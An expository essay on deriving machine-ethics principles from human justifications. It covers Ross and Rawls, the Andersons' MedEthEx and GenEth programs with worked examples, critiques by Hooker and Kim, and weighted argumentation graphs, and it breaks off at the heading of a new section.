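# Reason-based principles: deriving guidelines for autonomous systems from human justifications

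## What reason-based principles are

Reason-based machine ethics derives guidelines for autonomous systems, such as robots, driverless cars and language models, from the way people justify decisions to one another. Someone who defends a decision cites facts that counted in its favour, and often admits others that counted against it. Researchers using this approach collect such facts, work out which prevail when they conflict, and put the result in a form a machine can use.

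Suppose a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but on the way she sees a child drowning in a pond. She rescues the child and misses the dinner. When the friend asks what happened, she says that a child was drowning, and few friends would need more explanation. Moral philosophers have used versions of this case since the 1970s, and Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) use it in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* to explain to computer scientists how reasons work.

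The method has three steps. The first is to collect the reasons on each side. In the pond example, the child's danger was a reason to go into the water, and the promise was a reason to walk on. The second is to settle which reason prevails, either by ordering the reasons (danger to life comes before a dinner engagement) or by giving each one a numerical weight. In the third, a system applies the result to a case that nobody described to it. For example, a delivery robot due at a customer's door at seven comes across a man who has collapsed on the pavement. As in the pond example, a danger to life conflicts with a commitment to be somewhere on time, so under the ordering the robot should stop and call for help.

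A reason-based principle is a general guideline about which facts count for or against an action and which take priority when they conflict. The ordering is one example, but it leaves many cases undecided. If the child at the pond has only lost a ball, no life is in danger. The justifications collected so far don't settle whether retrieving a ball is worth being late, so someone has to ask people about that case too.

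When asked about a case, people may give a bare verdict, which is a judgement that an action is required, permitted or forbidden. Or they may give a justification, which states the reasons that show the action or verdict to be right. For example, "She had to save the child" is a verdict, while "The child would have died, and the dinner could wait" is a justification.

### Reasons and motives

The word "reason" has two meanings, and the difference matters when collecting reasons from people. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action. A motivating reason, or motive, is a consideration on which somebody acted. A single fact is often both. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister is considering a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax would reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it,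 and may also be her motive. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. His profits explain her action, but they are not a normative reason for her, as minister, to introduce the tax.

A person can also have a normative reason that does not motivate them. In *Reasons and motivation*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1997) imagined someone jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief motivates the jumper, but he has no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and he has not noticed, he has a normative reason not to jump, but that reason does not motivate him.

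An engineer writing guidelines for a care robot might ask a nurse why she let a patient skip his evening pill. She could answer that he had asked the staff not to wake him, which is a normative reason, or that she was behind on her round, which is at best a motive. Both answers may be true, and both are natural replies to "why?", but only the patient's request belongs in a guideline.

The opposite error is to record only what a person was thinking and miss a reason that clearly applied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner after its engines had lost all thrust and said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the potential loss of life. The danger to his passengers was clearly a normative reason for what he did, but a record of his thoughts would leave it out. Anyone who collects reasons for a machine therefore does better to ask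 what justified an action than what the person was thinking at the time.

Most philosophers hold that normative reasons are facts. In everyday speech, people also give the weather, a birthday, or a wish as a reason, but one can usually restate these with a "that" clause: that it will be sunny, that it is her birthday, that she wants to go. This also helps engineers, because a system can at least try to check whether a stated fact holds.

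### Reasons and overall verdicts

Knoks and Slavkovik draw on metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality, prudence and other sources of norms have in common. A standard distinction in this field is between contributory and overall judgements. A contributory judgement says which side one feature of a case counts on, for example that a promise is a reason to go to dinner. An overall judgement weighs every relevant feature to reach a final assessment, for example that someone is required to save a child. A machine needs overall judgements before it can act, and these are built from reasons.

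Two reasons can combine into more than one kind of verdict. Suppose a joke is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason to keep quiet. If the embarrassment outweighs the fun, one ought not to tell the joke. If neither outweighs the other, telling it is permitted but not required.

A stronger reason defeats a weaker one when it overrides it in a particular case, but the weaker one remains a reason. The woman at the pond did the right thing, yet she still feels that she should apologise to her friend because of her promise. If the friend had cancelled the dinner an hour earlier, the promise would no longer have bound her and she would have had nothing to apologise for. The delivery robot likewise needs to keep the customer's claim as a defeated reason once the collapsed man has taken priority. If it discards the claim, it has no ground for sending a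 message about the delay or for finishing the delivery afterwards.

Philosophers dispute how far the second step of the method, which compares the weight or strength of reasons, resembles arithmetic. Reasons do not seem simply to add up, their force can vary with context, and some pairs may not be comparable at all. Some philosophers also hold that certain moral reasons "silence" competing reasons instead of outweighing them. On this view, if an action would take an innocent life, its convenience to the killer no longer counts in its favor. Knoks and Slavkovik add that the relative importance of a child's welfare and a promise might be reversed in a different situation. The promise might matter more, for example, if the child had only a scraped knee and the promise had been made to a dying man. A priority, meaning an ordering that settles which of two conflicting reasons prevails, may therefore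 need to include the circumstances in which it holds. Such orderings are often written as default rules of the form "if this fact holds, do that", which a higher-priority rule can defeat.

The distinction between reasons and overall verdicts also separates two questions about explanation. The first is why it was right to save the child, and the answer is that she was dying. The second is why the fact that someone is dying is a reason to help, and the answer depends on a moral theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they produce, will point to the bad consequences of a death. A follower of Immanuel Kant will point to the respect that each person's dignity demands. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that the answer to the first question is compatible with either answer to the second. This helps the method, because a design team can agree that a danger to life is a reason to stop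 without first agreeing on why. But people who accept the same reasons can still rank them differently, and a difference in moral theory is one thing that might lead them to do so.

### Explaining, justifying, guiding

Knoks and Slavkovik take from the philosopher Daniel Whiting a list of three roles that reasons have in ordinary moral practice. Reasons explain why a person ought to act, may act or must act. They justify actions, since a person can cite them in defence of her own action or someone else's. They also guide action. A bystander who shouts "there's a child in the water" is pointing to a reason so that another person can use it in her own reasoning and act on it. A reason-based principle draws on all three roles. The danger to the man on the pavement explains why the robot ought to stop, the robot's operator can cite that danger to the customer, and the same consideration can guide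 the robot in the next case.

A fact may count in favour of an action without being able to guide the person who has to perform it. In a well-known puzzle, Nate loves surprise parties, but only if they surprise him, and one is waiting for him at home. The party seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he cannot act on it, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. Some philosophers think the example shows that this is possible. Others reply that the party is a reason for his friends to send him home, but not a reason for Nate to go.

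There is also a difference between being justified by the reasons there are and being justified by the reasons one has. The philosopher Judith Thomson described a person who comes home and flips a light switch. By an unforeseeable coincidence, this causes a flash of lightning in the neighbour's house that burns the neighbour badly. Given all the facts, she ought to have left the switch alone, but given what she knew, she did nothing wrong. Philosophers use "objective reasons" for the facts that count for or against an action, and "subjective reasons" for the beliefs that can make an action reasonable even when they are false.

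Philosophers disagree about whether both notions are needed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Thomson accepted the harsh-sounding conclusion that one ought not to flip the switch. Perspectivism is the rival view that a fact bears on what a person ought to do only if it is accessible to her, for instance because she knows it or is in a position to know it. Others keep both verdicts but use them for different purposes. In their view, deliberation and advice aim at what is right given all the facts, while blame and credit depend on what the person knew or believed.

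It seems best to judge machines both by the facts and by what their sensors recorded. Suppose the delivery robot drives past the collapsed man because its camera has classified him as a heap of bags. The robot should have stopped, given the facts, but it applied its principles correctly to what its sensors recorded, so the camera needs repair. If the robot had recognised the man and driven on anyway, the fault would lie with its principles or how it applied them, and a better camera would not help.

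### From Ross to reflective equilibrium

The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic statement of the idea that right action depends on several independent considerations, any of which can give way to another. In *The Right and the Good*, Ross (1930) considered a man who has promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose and who could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Everyone agrees that he may break it. There were already two simple theories about such conflicts. Kant held that duties such as keeping promises may not be broken to relieve distress. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce the most good, so the man should break his promise because preventing the accident does more good.

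Ross rejected both views. He used the accident as his case against Kant. His case against Moore was a man who can either keep a promise or do exactly as much good for someone to whom he has promised nothing. Ross would not hesitate to say that the man should keep the promise, but on Moore's theory it should make no difference which he does. The promise must therefore count for something apart from the good that keeping it brings about.

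Ross's own account rests on what he called prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if some feature of it, such as that it keeps a promise, would make it one's actual duty if it had no other morally significant features. Ross apologised for the phrase, because "prima facie" suggests a mere appearance and he meant an objective feature of the situation. His provisional list contained duties of fidelity (keeping promises and not lying), reparation for wrongs one has done, gratitude, justice, beneficence, self-improvement and not injuring others. Some interpreters hold that a prima facie duty is simply a moral reason. That reading is controversial, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) quotes Ross calling a promise a reason for its own fulfilment.

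Ross gave no complete ranking of duties. He thought the duty not to harm was more stringent than the duty to help, and that keeping a promise normally comes before helping, unless the good at stake is very great and the promise comparatively trivial. In other cases, a person has to study the situation until she reaches a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is more pressing. Ross anticipated the objection that this leaves people without a principle for hard cases. He replied that Moore was no better off, since a follower of Moore who has to choose between producing knowledge and producing pleasure must also rely on opinion. This is a fair reply to Moore, but it is little help to an engineer, who cannot tell a robot to reflect until it forms an opinion and so needs another source for the priorities.

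Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed a procedure for deriving ethical principles from the judgements of "competent judges". These judges need no more than normal intelligence, but they must know the facts of the case and the ordinary consequences of actions, look for reasons on both sides, be willing to reconsider, take account of their own biases, and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. Rawls did not define competent judges by their conclusions, because if people had to accept certain principles to count as competent, their agreement could not support those principles.

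Only some of the judgements that competent judges make qualify as "considered". The judge must have nothing to fear or gain from the decision. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, and everyone concerned must have had a chance to state their side. The judge must feel certain, and competent judges must generally agree on similar cases over time. The judge must also not have reached the judgement by consciously applying an ethical principle, because a judgement derived from a principle is not an independent test of that principle.

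The theorist then looks for what Rawls called an explication, a set of principles that would lead any competent person who applied them to the same cases to the same judgements. Rawls set four tests for these principles. They should fit the judgements, win acceptance in open discussion, and help to settle questions that were previously troublesome, such as the justification of punishment. The last test is whether people will keep a principle when it conflicts with one of their judgements. For example, people often blame others for character traits that those others could not have changed by choice. When shown the principle that nobody deserves blame for such traits, they frequently keep the principle and withdraw the blame.

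This is close to what reason-based machine ethics does, but Rawls worked with less information. A considered judgement, as he defined it, gives a preference among competing interests without the reasons for it. The theorist has to supply the principle, and many principles will fit the same verdicts. For example, the verdict that the woman ought to save the drowning child fits both "danger to life comes before promises" and "children come before adults". Further verdicts would eventually distinguish the two principles, but asking the judge for her reasons may do so at once. Rawls also excluded judgements on hypothetical cases. Designers of new machines can hardly do the same, since many of the situations they need to cover have not yet occurred.

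In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls called the back-and-forth in his fourth test reflective equilibrium. One compares principles with judgements about particular cases, revises whichever seems less credible on reflection, and continues until the two agree. The agreement is provisional, because a new case can upset it. Ross would have allowed less revision. He too thought that some moral convictions are mistaken, but he would give one up only when it conflicted with other convictions that stood up better to reflection, and never because a theory required it. Anyone who builds principles from people's answers will face this disagreement when a principle fits forty answers but conflicts with the forty-first. They will have to decide whether to amend the principle or go back to the person who gave that answer.

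### Rule-based and outcome-based systems

A rule-based system follows norms that its designers have fixed in advance. A delivery robot, for example, might have the norms "never enter a private garden" and "always stop for a person lying on the ground". Knoks and Slavkovik describe a similar approach in research on normative multi-agent systems, where many programs interact under shared norms. Researchers in that field stipulate that a set of norms is moral or reflects human values, and then count an agent's behaviour as moral insofar as it complies with those norms.

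An outcome-based system chooses actions using numerical scores assigned to their results. Its designers might give a delivery robot ten points for a parcel that arrives on time and take away five hundred if it injures someone. The robot then picks the action with the highest expected total. Designers often use the scores earlier, as rewards during training.

Reinforcement learning is the usual name for such training, in which the system learns by trial and error. At each moment it is in some state, which for the robot might include its position, its battery level and the people nearby. It picks one of the available actions, arrives in a new state, and receives a number, the reward, which is negative if the designers want to penalise the step. Over many rounds it adjusts its choices to collect more reward in total. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to every state. The policy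 that collects the most total reward may include penalised steps if they lead to larger rewards later.

Knoks and Slavkovik discuss an experiment with the video game Pac-Man, in which a program steers a figure through a maze of dots and ghosts. The program earned 10 points for eating a dot, 500 for clearing all the dots and 200 for eating a ghost in its "scared" phase, and it lost 500 for colliding with any other ghost. A scared ghost was worth as much as twenty dots, so hunting them was a good way to raise the score. The experimenters wanted a Pac-Man that would leave ghosts alone. They used a technique called inverse reinforcement learning to infer, from demonstrations of the behaviour they wanted, rewards that would produce it. They then trained a second policy on those rewards. Another component of the program chose which of the two policies to follow at each moment.

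Designers can write rewards by hand or derive them from examples or people's opinions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and the training process turns these judgments into the reward.

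## A principle learned from ethicists' verdicts

People's judgements can also train a program that produces an explicit principle instead of a reward. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson have worked on such programs since the early 2000s. Their programs take cases in which ethicists agree on the right action and search for a principle that gives the same answers. The ethicists specify which duties are at stake in each case and what ought to be done, and the program infers how the duties rank.

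Their first program, Jeremy, did not learn from cases but applied hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure. For each person affected, a user estimated how much pleasure or displeasure an action would bring (from 2 to −2) and how likely this was (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). The program multiplied the two numbers for each person and added up the results. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, gave up the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five. They turned to Ross's duties and looked for a procedure for settling conflicts between them, which Ross had not supplied.

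### Scoring a refusal of treatment

The procedure first appeared in MedEthEx, an adviser for one kind of medical dilemma, in which a health worker has recommended a treatment and a competent adult patient has refused it. The worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for the patient's autonomy.

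Each action gets a number for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. For nonmaleficence, −2 means the action will probably lead to severe harm that the worker could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent severe harm. The numbers for beneficence measure changes in the patient's quality of life in the same way. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting the patient's decision scores +2 if it is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. A decision is fully autonomous if the patient adequately understands the situation and neither outside pressure nor things like pain or irrational fear have distorted the decision.

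In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The drug would almost certainly cure an infection that will otherwise probably kill him. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 for nonmaleficence, +2 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy, while accepting his refusal scores −2, −2 and +2. The agreed verdict is to accept, because a competent adult should have control over what happens to his own body. The training case is made by subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's, which gives −4, −4 and +3. A difference is positive when the duty favours the right action, as autonomy does here, and negative when it favours the wrong one.

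Anderson and colleagues trained MedEthEx on four such cases. They took the verdicts from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the ethicist on their own team.

| What the patient refuses, and why | Right action | Nonmaleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic for a deadly infection; religious belief | Accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| Medicine that only eases a virus's symptoms; a false rumour about its safety | Accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
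| Chemotherapy that would add a few months of life; he has convinced himself that he has no cancer | Try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Safe surgery to remove a large growth on the face; apparent depression | Try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

The program also forms the opposite of each case by swapping the two actions, which reverses the signs. The opposite of the antibiotic case is +4, +4 and −3. A satisfactory principle must be true of the four cases and false of their four opposites.

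### How the program finds the principle

Inductive logic programming is a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. In the Andersons' programs each rule, or clause, sets a minimum for the difference on every duty:

Δnonmaleficence ≥ v₁ and Δbeneficence ≥ v₂ and Δautonomy ≥ v₃

Δ is the first action's score minus the second's. The first action is preferable if the differences reach all three minimums in at least one clause.

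The four medical cases illustrate the search that Anderson and Anderson (2014) describe in *GenEth*. The program starts with a clause whose minimums are all −4, the lowest possible difference. All eight examples pass, so the clause does not separate the cases from their opposites. The program then raises the minimums until every opposite fails. Raising the minimum for autonomy to +3 is enough, since the opposites have autonomy differences of −3, −2, +2 and +2. Only the antibiotic case still passes, so the program keeps this clause and starts another for the other three cases.

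The clause for the virus case needs three limits. A minimum of −1 for autonomy excludes the opposites of the antibiotic and virus cases. A minimum of −1 for nonmaleficence excludes the opposite of the chemotherapy case, and a minimum of −3 for beneficence excludes the opposite of the surgery case. Two more clauses complete the principle. The chemotherapy clause requires at least +1 for nonmaleficence, and the surgery clause requires at least +3 for beneficence. Both allow an autonomy difference as low as −2.

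The four clauses require trying again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or forgo a large benefit. Otherwise, they require accepting the decision. Nobody had given the program this principle. Anderson and colleagues noted that it is consistent with Ross's view that harm is more serious than the loss of a benefit.

The principle also applies to patients the ethicists never considered, such as one who refuses an injection because she is terrified of needles, though it would prevent a stroke and make her life somewhat easier. Trying again scores +2, +1 and −1, and accepting her refusal scores −2, −1 and +1. The differences in favour of trying again are +4, +2 and −2, which satisfy the chemotherapy clause, so the worker should try again. If she had no such fear and had thought the matter through, accepting would score +2 for autonomy.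 The differences in favour of accepting would then be −4, −2 and +3, which satisfy the antibiotic clause, so the worker should accept her refusal.

With three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, the dilemma has only eighteen possible cases. The four clauses decide all of them, eleven for accepting and seven for trying again. Covering every case is a modest achievement, because each clause extends as far as the known cases with the opposite verdict allow. Anderson and colleagues conceded that some of this extension is speculative. If ethicists later disagree with an answer, their verdict becomes a new training case and the program revises the principle. Anderson and colleagues compared the process to Rawls's reflective equilibrium, although here only the principle changes unless the ethicists choose to reconsider a verdict.

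A simpler method would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. Anderson and Anderson rejected it, arguing that fixed weights cannot capture how duties interact, and the four training cases support their argument. The antibiotic case requires three times the weight of autonomy to exceed four times the combined weight of the other two duties. The chemotherapy case requires that combined weight to exceed the weight of autonomy. Both conditions can hold only if autonomy has a negative weight, and then no weight for beneficence fits both the virus case and the surgery case.

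However, the difficulty comes partly from the scale. If the ethicists had scored the acceptance of a fully autonomous refusal as +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for nonmaleficence, 0.6 for beneficence and 1 for autonomy would have reproduced all eighteen answers. The clauses depend less on such choices because they check only whether a difference reaches a minimum.

### GenEth and the robot

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties. GenEth, its successor, builds the list in dialogue with an ethicist and can work in any domain. The ethicist enters a case, names its ethically relevant features, gives the degree of each one and says which action is right. The program then infers a duty to maximise or minimise each feature. If two cases have the same features to the same degrees but opposite verdicts, GenEth reports a contradiction. Unless one of the verdicts was a mistake, the ethicist has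 to find a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer range of degrees.

One of the domains was assisted driving, where the question is whether an automatic system should take control from the driver. The ethicist judged that the system should take over from a driver who drifts in and out of the lane for no visible reason, but not from one who is speeding a passenger to hospital. The hospital case added two features, the speed limit and imminent harm to persons. GenEth derived a principle with five clauses from six cases. Roughly, the system should take over to keep the car in its lane, to prevent a collision or harm to people, or to stop speeding, unless the speeding may be saving a life.

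The clause about speeding shows the risk of generalising so widely. It came from a case in which a driver was greatly exceeding the limit with no apparent excuse, but its minimum for the speed-limit duty is only +1. If the ethicist scores mild speeding one degree either side of zero, the system will also take control from a driver who is slightly over the limit. Anderson and Anderson acknowledged that six cases do not cover everything such a system should do and expected further cases to refine the principle.

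Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, proposed using principles of this kind to control a robot, an approach they called "case-supported principle-based behavior". At each decision, the robot scores every available action, sorts the actions with the principle and carries out one of the best. An engineer can trace the robot's choice to the clause that determined it and to the ethicists' cases that support the clause.

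They had already built a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, to remind patients about medication. A human overseer told the robot when a dose was due, how much harm missing it could cause and after how many hours, and how much good the dose would do and when that benefit would be lost. The robot adjusted its scores as the hours passed.

In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson reported a principle for the same task that shows the effect. When a patient refuses a dose, the robot can notify the overseer or leave the patient alone. If missing the dose would do one degree of harm, notifying scores +1 for minimising harm and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores −1 and +1. The difference is +2 on harm and −2 on autonomy. The principle requires a difference of only +1 on harm, so the robot notifies the overseer. If the patient would only lose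 a little comfort, there is no difference on harm and the difference on benefit is +2. The principle requires +3 on benefit, so the robot respects the refusal. The robot can therefore accept a refusal at noon but notify the overseer at four o'clock if missing the dose would by then do harm.

### The Ethical Turing Test

To check the principles, Anderson and Anderson adapted Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence. In their version, ethicists and the program answer the same dilemmas, and the program passes if a significant number of its answers match theirs. Five ethicists, one of them a member of the project, answered 28 questions about medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of their 140 answers, 123 (about 88 per cent) matched the program's. At most two of the five ethicists disagreed with the program on any question.

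The figure should be discounted somewhat, because the project's own ethicist agreed with the program on every question. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions were also training cases, on which the program was bound to give the verdict it had learned. On those questions, the test measured whether other ethicists shared the training verdicts, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how well the principle handles new cases. Anderson and Anderson gave no separate total for the new questions.

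They thought rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would raise the score. It might, but a robot's users will not describe their situations that way. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because ethicists read the situation differently from the person who scored it, and improving the principle would not remove that disagreement.

All of this work is now more than a decade old, but the project's website, Machine Ethics, lists later projects on explaining a robot's decisions (from 2018), bringing public opinion into policy decisions (from 2020) and computational ethics (from 2022). The work on explanation began from a gap in the earlier design. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes an eldercare robot with six possible actions and seven duties. The robot reduces its situation to ten yes-or-no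 facts, such as whether the battery is low or the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which the project's ethicist trained with examples, turns these facts into duty scores, and the learned principle uses the scores to sort the actions.

Liao and colleagues admitted that the existing version could not explain why it had taken an action, because much of the knowledge behind each decision was implicit. They proposed to write that knowledge out as arguments for and against each action, with a record of which arguments defeat which. GenEth's explicit principle, one of its main attractions, explains only the last step of a decision. For example, a nurse who asks why the robot called her also needs to know why it scored a missed pill as harmful.

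### The objection from intuition

The most developed criticism of the programme comes from J. N. Hooker and Tae Wan Kim of Carnegie Mellon University, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They agreed with the Andersons that machines should follow principles and that these should protect people's dignity, but objected to learning the principles from ethicists' intuitions. Experiments have found that moral intuitions shift with morally irrelevant features of a situation, and Hooker and Kim doubted that ethicists do any better. Their evidence for this doubt was indirect. They relied on a review of whether ethicists live up to their own moral beliefs, and said so in a footnote.

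*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) offers better evidence, citing several studies in which professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases were as open to bias and irrelevant factors as those of lay people. This is a problem for a method that learns from one ethicist. It matters less if several ethicists judge each case independently and the program learns only from verdicts they share, because one person's errors will tend to be excluded, though a bias shared by the whole profession would remain. The Andersons required consensus in principle, but MedEthEx drew on a single book and one ethicist whose views they took to reflect the general opinion.

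Kim and colleagues also argued that facts about what people judge to be right cannot show what is right. The inference would work with an added premise, such as that machines ought to do what ethicists agree on, but that premise needs its own justification. The Andersons could reply, with Ross, that ethics has to start with the convictions of thoughtful people as its evidence. Much of the dispute depends on whether one accepts that reply or thinks ethics can start from reason alone.

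Hooker and Kim made a separate complaint about autonomy. They imagined a company that gives false testimony to send a manager to prison because this will satisfy the media and raise the share price for ten thousand shareholders. To condemn the plan, they argued, the Andersons' system would have to score the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the wrong to the manager is the same.

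This argument works against a system that adds up scores, but the Andersons' learned principles don't work that way. In the antibiotic case, the differences sum to −5 against accepting the refusal, yet the principle still favours accepting it. A clause could protect the manager in the same way, however many shareholders stood to gain. But the program would have such a clause only if ethicists had given it suitable cases, and the score would still not show what about the company's plan violates her autonomy.

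Hooker and Kim pressed that last point with the medication reminder. When a patient refuses a pill that would only make her more comfortable, the Andersons judge that the robot should not notify the overseer, because notifying would violate her autonomy. Hooker and Kim looked in Buchanan and Brock's book for an argument to support this and found only expert opinion. Hooker and Kim hold that one person violates another's autonomy by interfering with what the other plans to do. The patient may prefer that nobody finds out, but she has no plan that the notification would block.

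### Deriving the rules from first principles

Hooker and Kim's alternative is deontological, meaning that it judges actions by whether they conform to duties or rules. It assumes that a person who acts for reasons is committed to a conditional of the form "if these reasons hold, do this," which Hooker and Kim call an action plan. To be consistent, anyone who takes certain reasons to justify an action must accept that those reasons justify it for everyone they apply to. Hooker and Kim derive three tests from this requirement.

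Under the generalisation test, an agent must be able to believe rationally that her reasons would still hold, and that she could still act on them, if everyone with those reasons did the same. Kim and colleagues write it as:

◇P(∀x(C(x) ⇒ A(x)) ∧ C(a) ∧ A(a))

C stands for the reasons, A for the action and a for the agent. P means "it is physically possible that", and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". Someone who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails the test. If everybody with those reasons stole, shops would lock up their watches and he could no longer get away with it.

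The autonomy test forbids a plan that the agent must rationally believe to be inconsistent with another person's ethical plan, unless that person has given informed consent. Pulling a pedestrian away from a car she has not noticed is consistent with her plan to cross if no cars were coming. The utility test then requires the agent to choose a plan that passes the other two tests and that the agent can rationally believe will do at least as much good as any other plan that passes them.

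Observation can still help in applying the principles. Suppose an ambulance's software will use the siren whenever this would shorten a journey. Applying the generalisation test requires knowing whether a siren would still clear the road if every ambulance used one on every trip. Surveys of drivers could help to answer that factual question. People's answers supply facts to which the principles apply, but Kim and colleagues insist that the principles themselves should never come from such answers.

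Hooker and Kim changed the medication robot example so that the patient would lose some privileges if the robot notified the overseer. The robot may then notify the overseer if the patient agreed to such a policy on entering the institution, understood it and had a realistic alternative. This condition is more useful than a bare score because the robot has a fact to check and the institution knows what it has to do before it installs the robot.

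The method still requires judgement, because somebody must decide how generally to describe the reasons in a plan, and the verdict can depend on that choice. An ambulance driver who uses his siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss might pass the generalisation test, since that situation is rare, but he fails if his reason is described more generally as the importance of being on time. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true to the agent's reasoning, but for a machine that description comes from a programmer. They also don't analyse the concept of interference.

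An example from Kim and colleagues raises a further doubt. A pedestrian runs in front of a car that has another vehicle close behind it. Failing to brake is inconsistent with the pedestrian's plans, so it violates her autonomy. Braking passes the autonomy test because the vehicle behind could possibly stop in time, even if this is improbable. Since only braking passes, the utility test is not applied. The analysis therefore ignores the likelihood of a crash with the vehicle behind and the number of people it might injure, which seem to be just what a driver should consider. Many ethicists would probably want to revise the rule after seeing this result, and they would then be relying on an intuition about a case.

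### Acting only where ethicists agree

Anderson and Anderson held that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. They expected this to be a minor restriction, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat them than on how they should treat one another. They also suspected that ethics looks more contentious than it is, since people discuss hard cases more than settled ones. In *GenEth*, a journal version of the earlier paper, Anderson and Anderson (2018) still predicted that consensus would emerge in many of the areas where autonomous systems are likely to work.

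When two ethicists reach different verdicts, GenEth can help locate their disagreement. Their entries show whether they saw different features in the case, gave the same features different degrees, or ranked the duties differently. A disagreement about degrees may disappear once both know the facts, but further facts may not resolve one about ranking.

How much the restriction excludes depends on what counts as consensus. In the Ethical Turing Test, all five ethicists agreed with the program on 17 of the 28 questions. Anderson and Anderson counted the other 11 as consensus too, because a majority sided with the program. If consensus means unanimity, more than a third of the questions fall outside what a machine may decide. The most contested domain was refusal of treatment, the dilemma for which the Andersons had built MedEthEx. They replied that an autonomous system was less likely to work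 there.

Hooker and Kim objected that a machine may have to choose, since doing nothing is also a choice. The Andersons can answer part of this by refusing to deploy machines in contested domains, but contested cases also arise in domains where ethicists mostly agree. For many machines, handing such cases to a human would be a sensible safeguard. But the medication robot hands over a case by notifying the overseer, and the ethicists' disagreement would be about whether it should do that without the patient's consent.

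## Estimating how much each reason weighs

The Andersons rejected weighted sums because no fixed weights for their three duties fitted their cases. *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) uses sums again, but gives a weight to each reason instead of each duty. This removes the Andersons' difficulty, because a severe harm and a mild one can be separate reasons with unrelated weights. For example, one set of weights reproduces the answers to all eighteen of the Andersons' possible cases of refused treatment. In favour of accepting the refusal, a fully autonomous refusal weighs 5 and a less autonomous one weighs 1.5. Against accepting it, any harm weighs 2, a large benefit 2 and a small benefit 1.

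Alcaraz and colleagues wanted a program to find such weights itself. The program receives a set of cases, each listing the reasons present and the verdict, and searches for weights that reproduce the verdicts. It then applies those weights to new cases.

### From reasons to a verdict

Philosophers often picture reasons as lying on a pair of scales. In *Reason based detachment*, Knoks and van der Torre say this model is dominant and often taken for granted, though it has detractors. Alcaraz and colleagues represented the scales as a weighted argumentation graph, a diagram in which points stand for considerations, arrows show what each consideration bears on, and numbers give their strength. Streit, de Wit and Knoks (2023) had already modelled reasons this way in *Reasons in Weighted Argumentation Graphs*.

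In the paper's example, a man has promised his mother that he will eat a piece of cake, but his hungry niece is sitting beside him, and he must either eat it or give it to her. The promise and his own pleasure favour eating it, with a weight of 2 each. The niece's hunger (3) and her pleasure (2) favour giving it to her. Earlier that day she stole a toy from another child, which is a reason with a weight of 3 against rewarding her with cake.

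Two further facts change the weights of these reasons without being reasons themselves. The niece sincerely regrets the theft, which reduces its weight from 3 to 1. Alcaraz and colleagues call such a fact an attenuator, and a fact that increases a weight an amplifier. The mother also releases the man from his promise. This is an undercutter, a fact that reduces a reason's weight to zero, as when the friend in the pond example cancels the dinner. A reason has a default weight before any such change and a final weight after it.

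Each option then gets a score:

score = final weights of the reasons for it − final weights of the reasons against it

The option with the highest score is required. If several options tie for highest, all of them are permitted and none is required. Every other option is forbidden. The last row of this table is the original example, and the other rows apply the same weights to variants of it.

| Mother releases him? | Niece regrets the theft? | Score for eating | Score for giving | Verdict |
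|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 4 | 2 | Eating required |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2 | Both permitted |
| No | Yes | 4 | 4 | Both permitted |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | 4 | Giving required |

Alcaraz and colleagues tried four formulas for the effect of amplifiers and attenuators. The additive formula adds or subtracts the modifier's weight. The multiplicative formula multiplies or divides by one plus that weight, and the other two mix these operations. In the cake example, all four reduce the theft's weight from 3 to 1, and none changes the last step, in which the reasons are summed.

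### Searching for the weights

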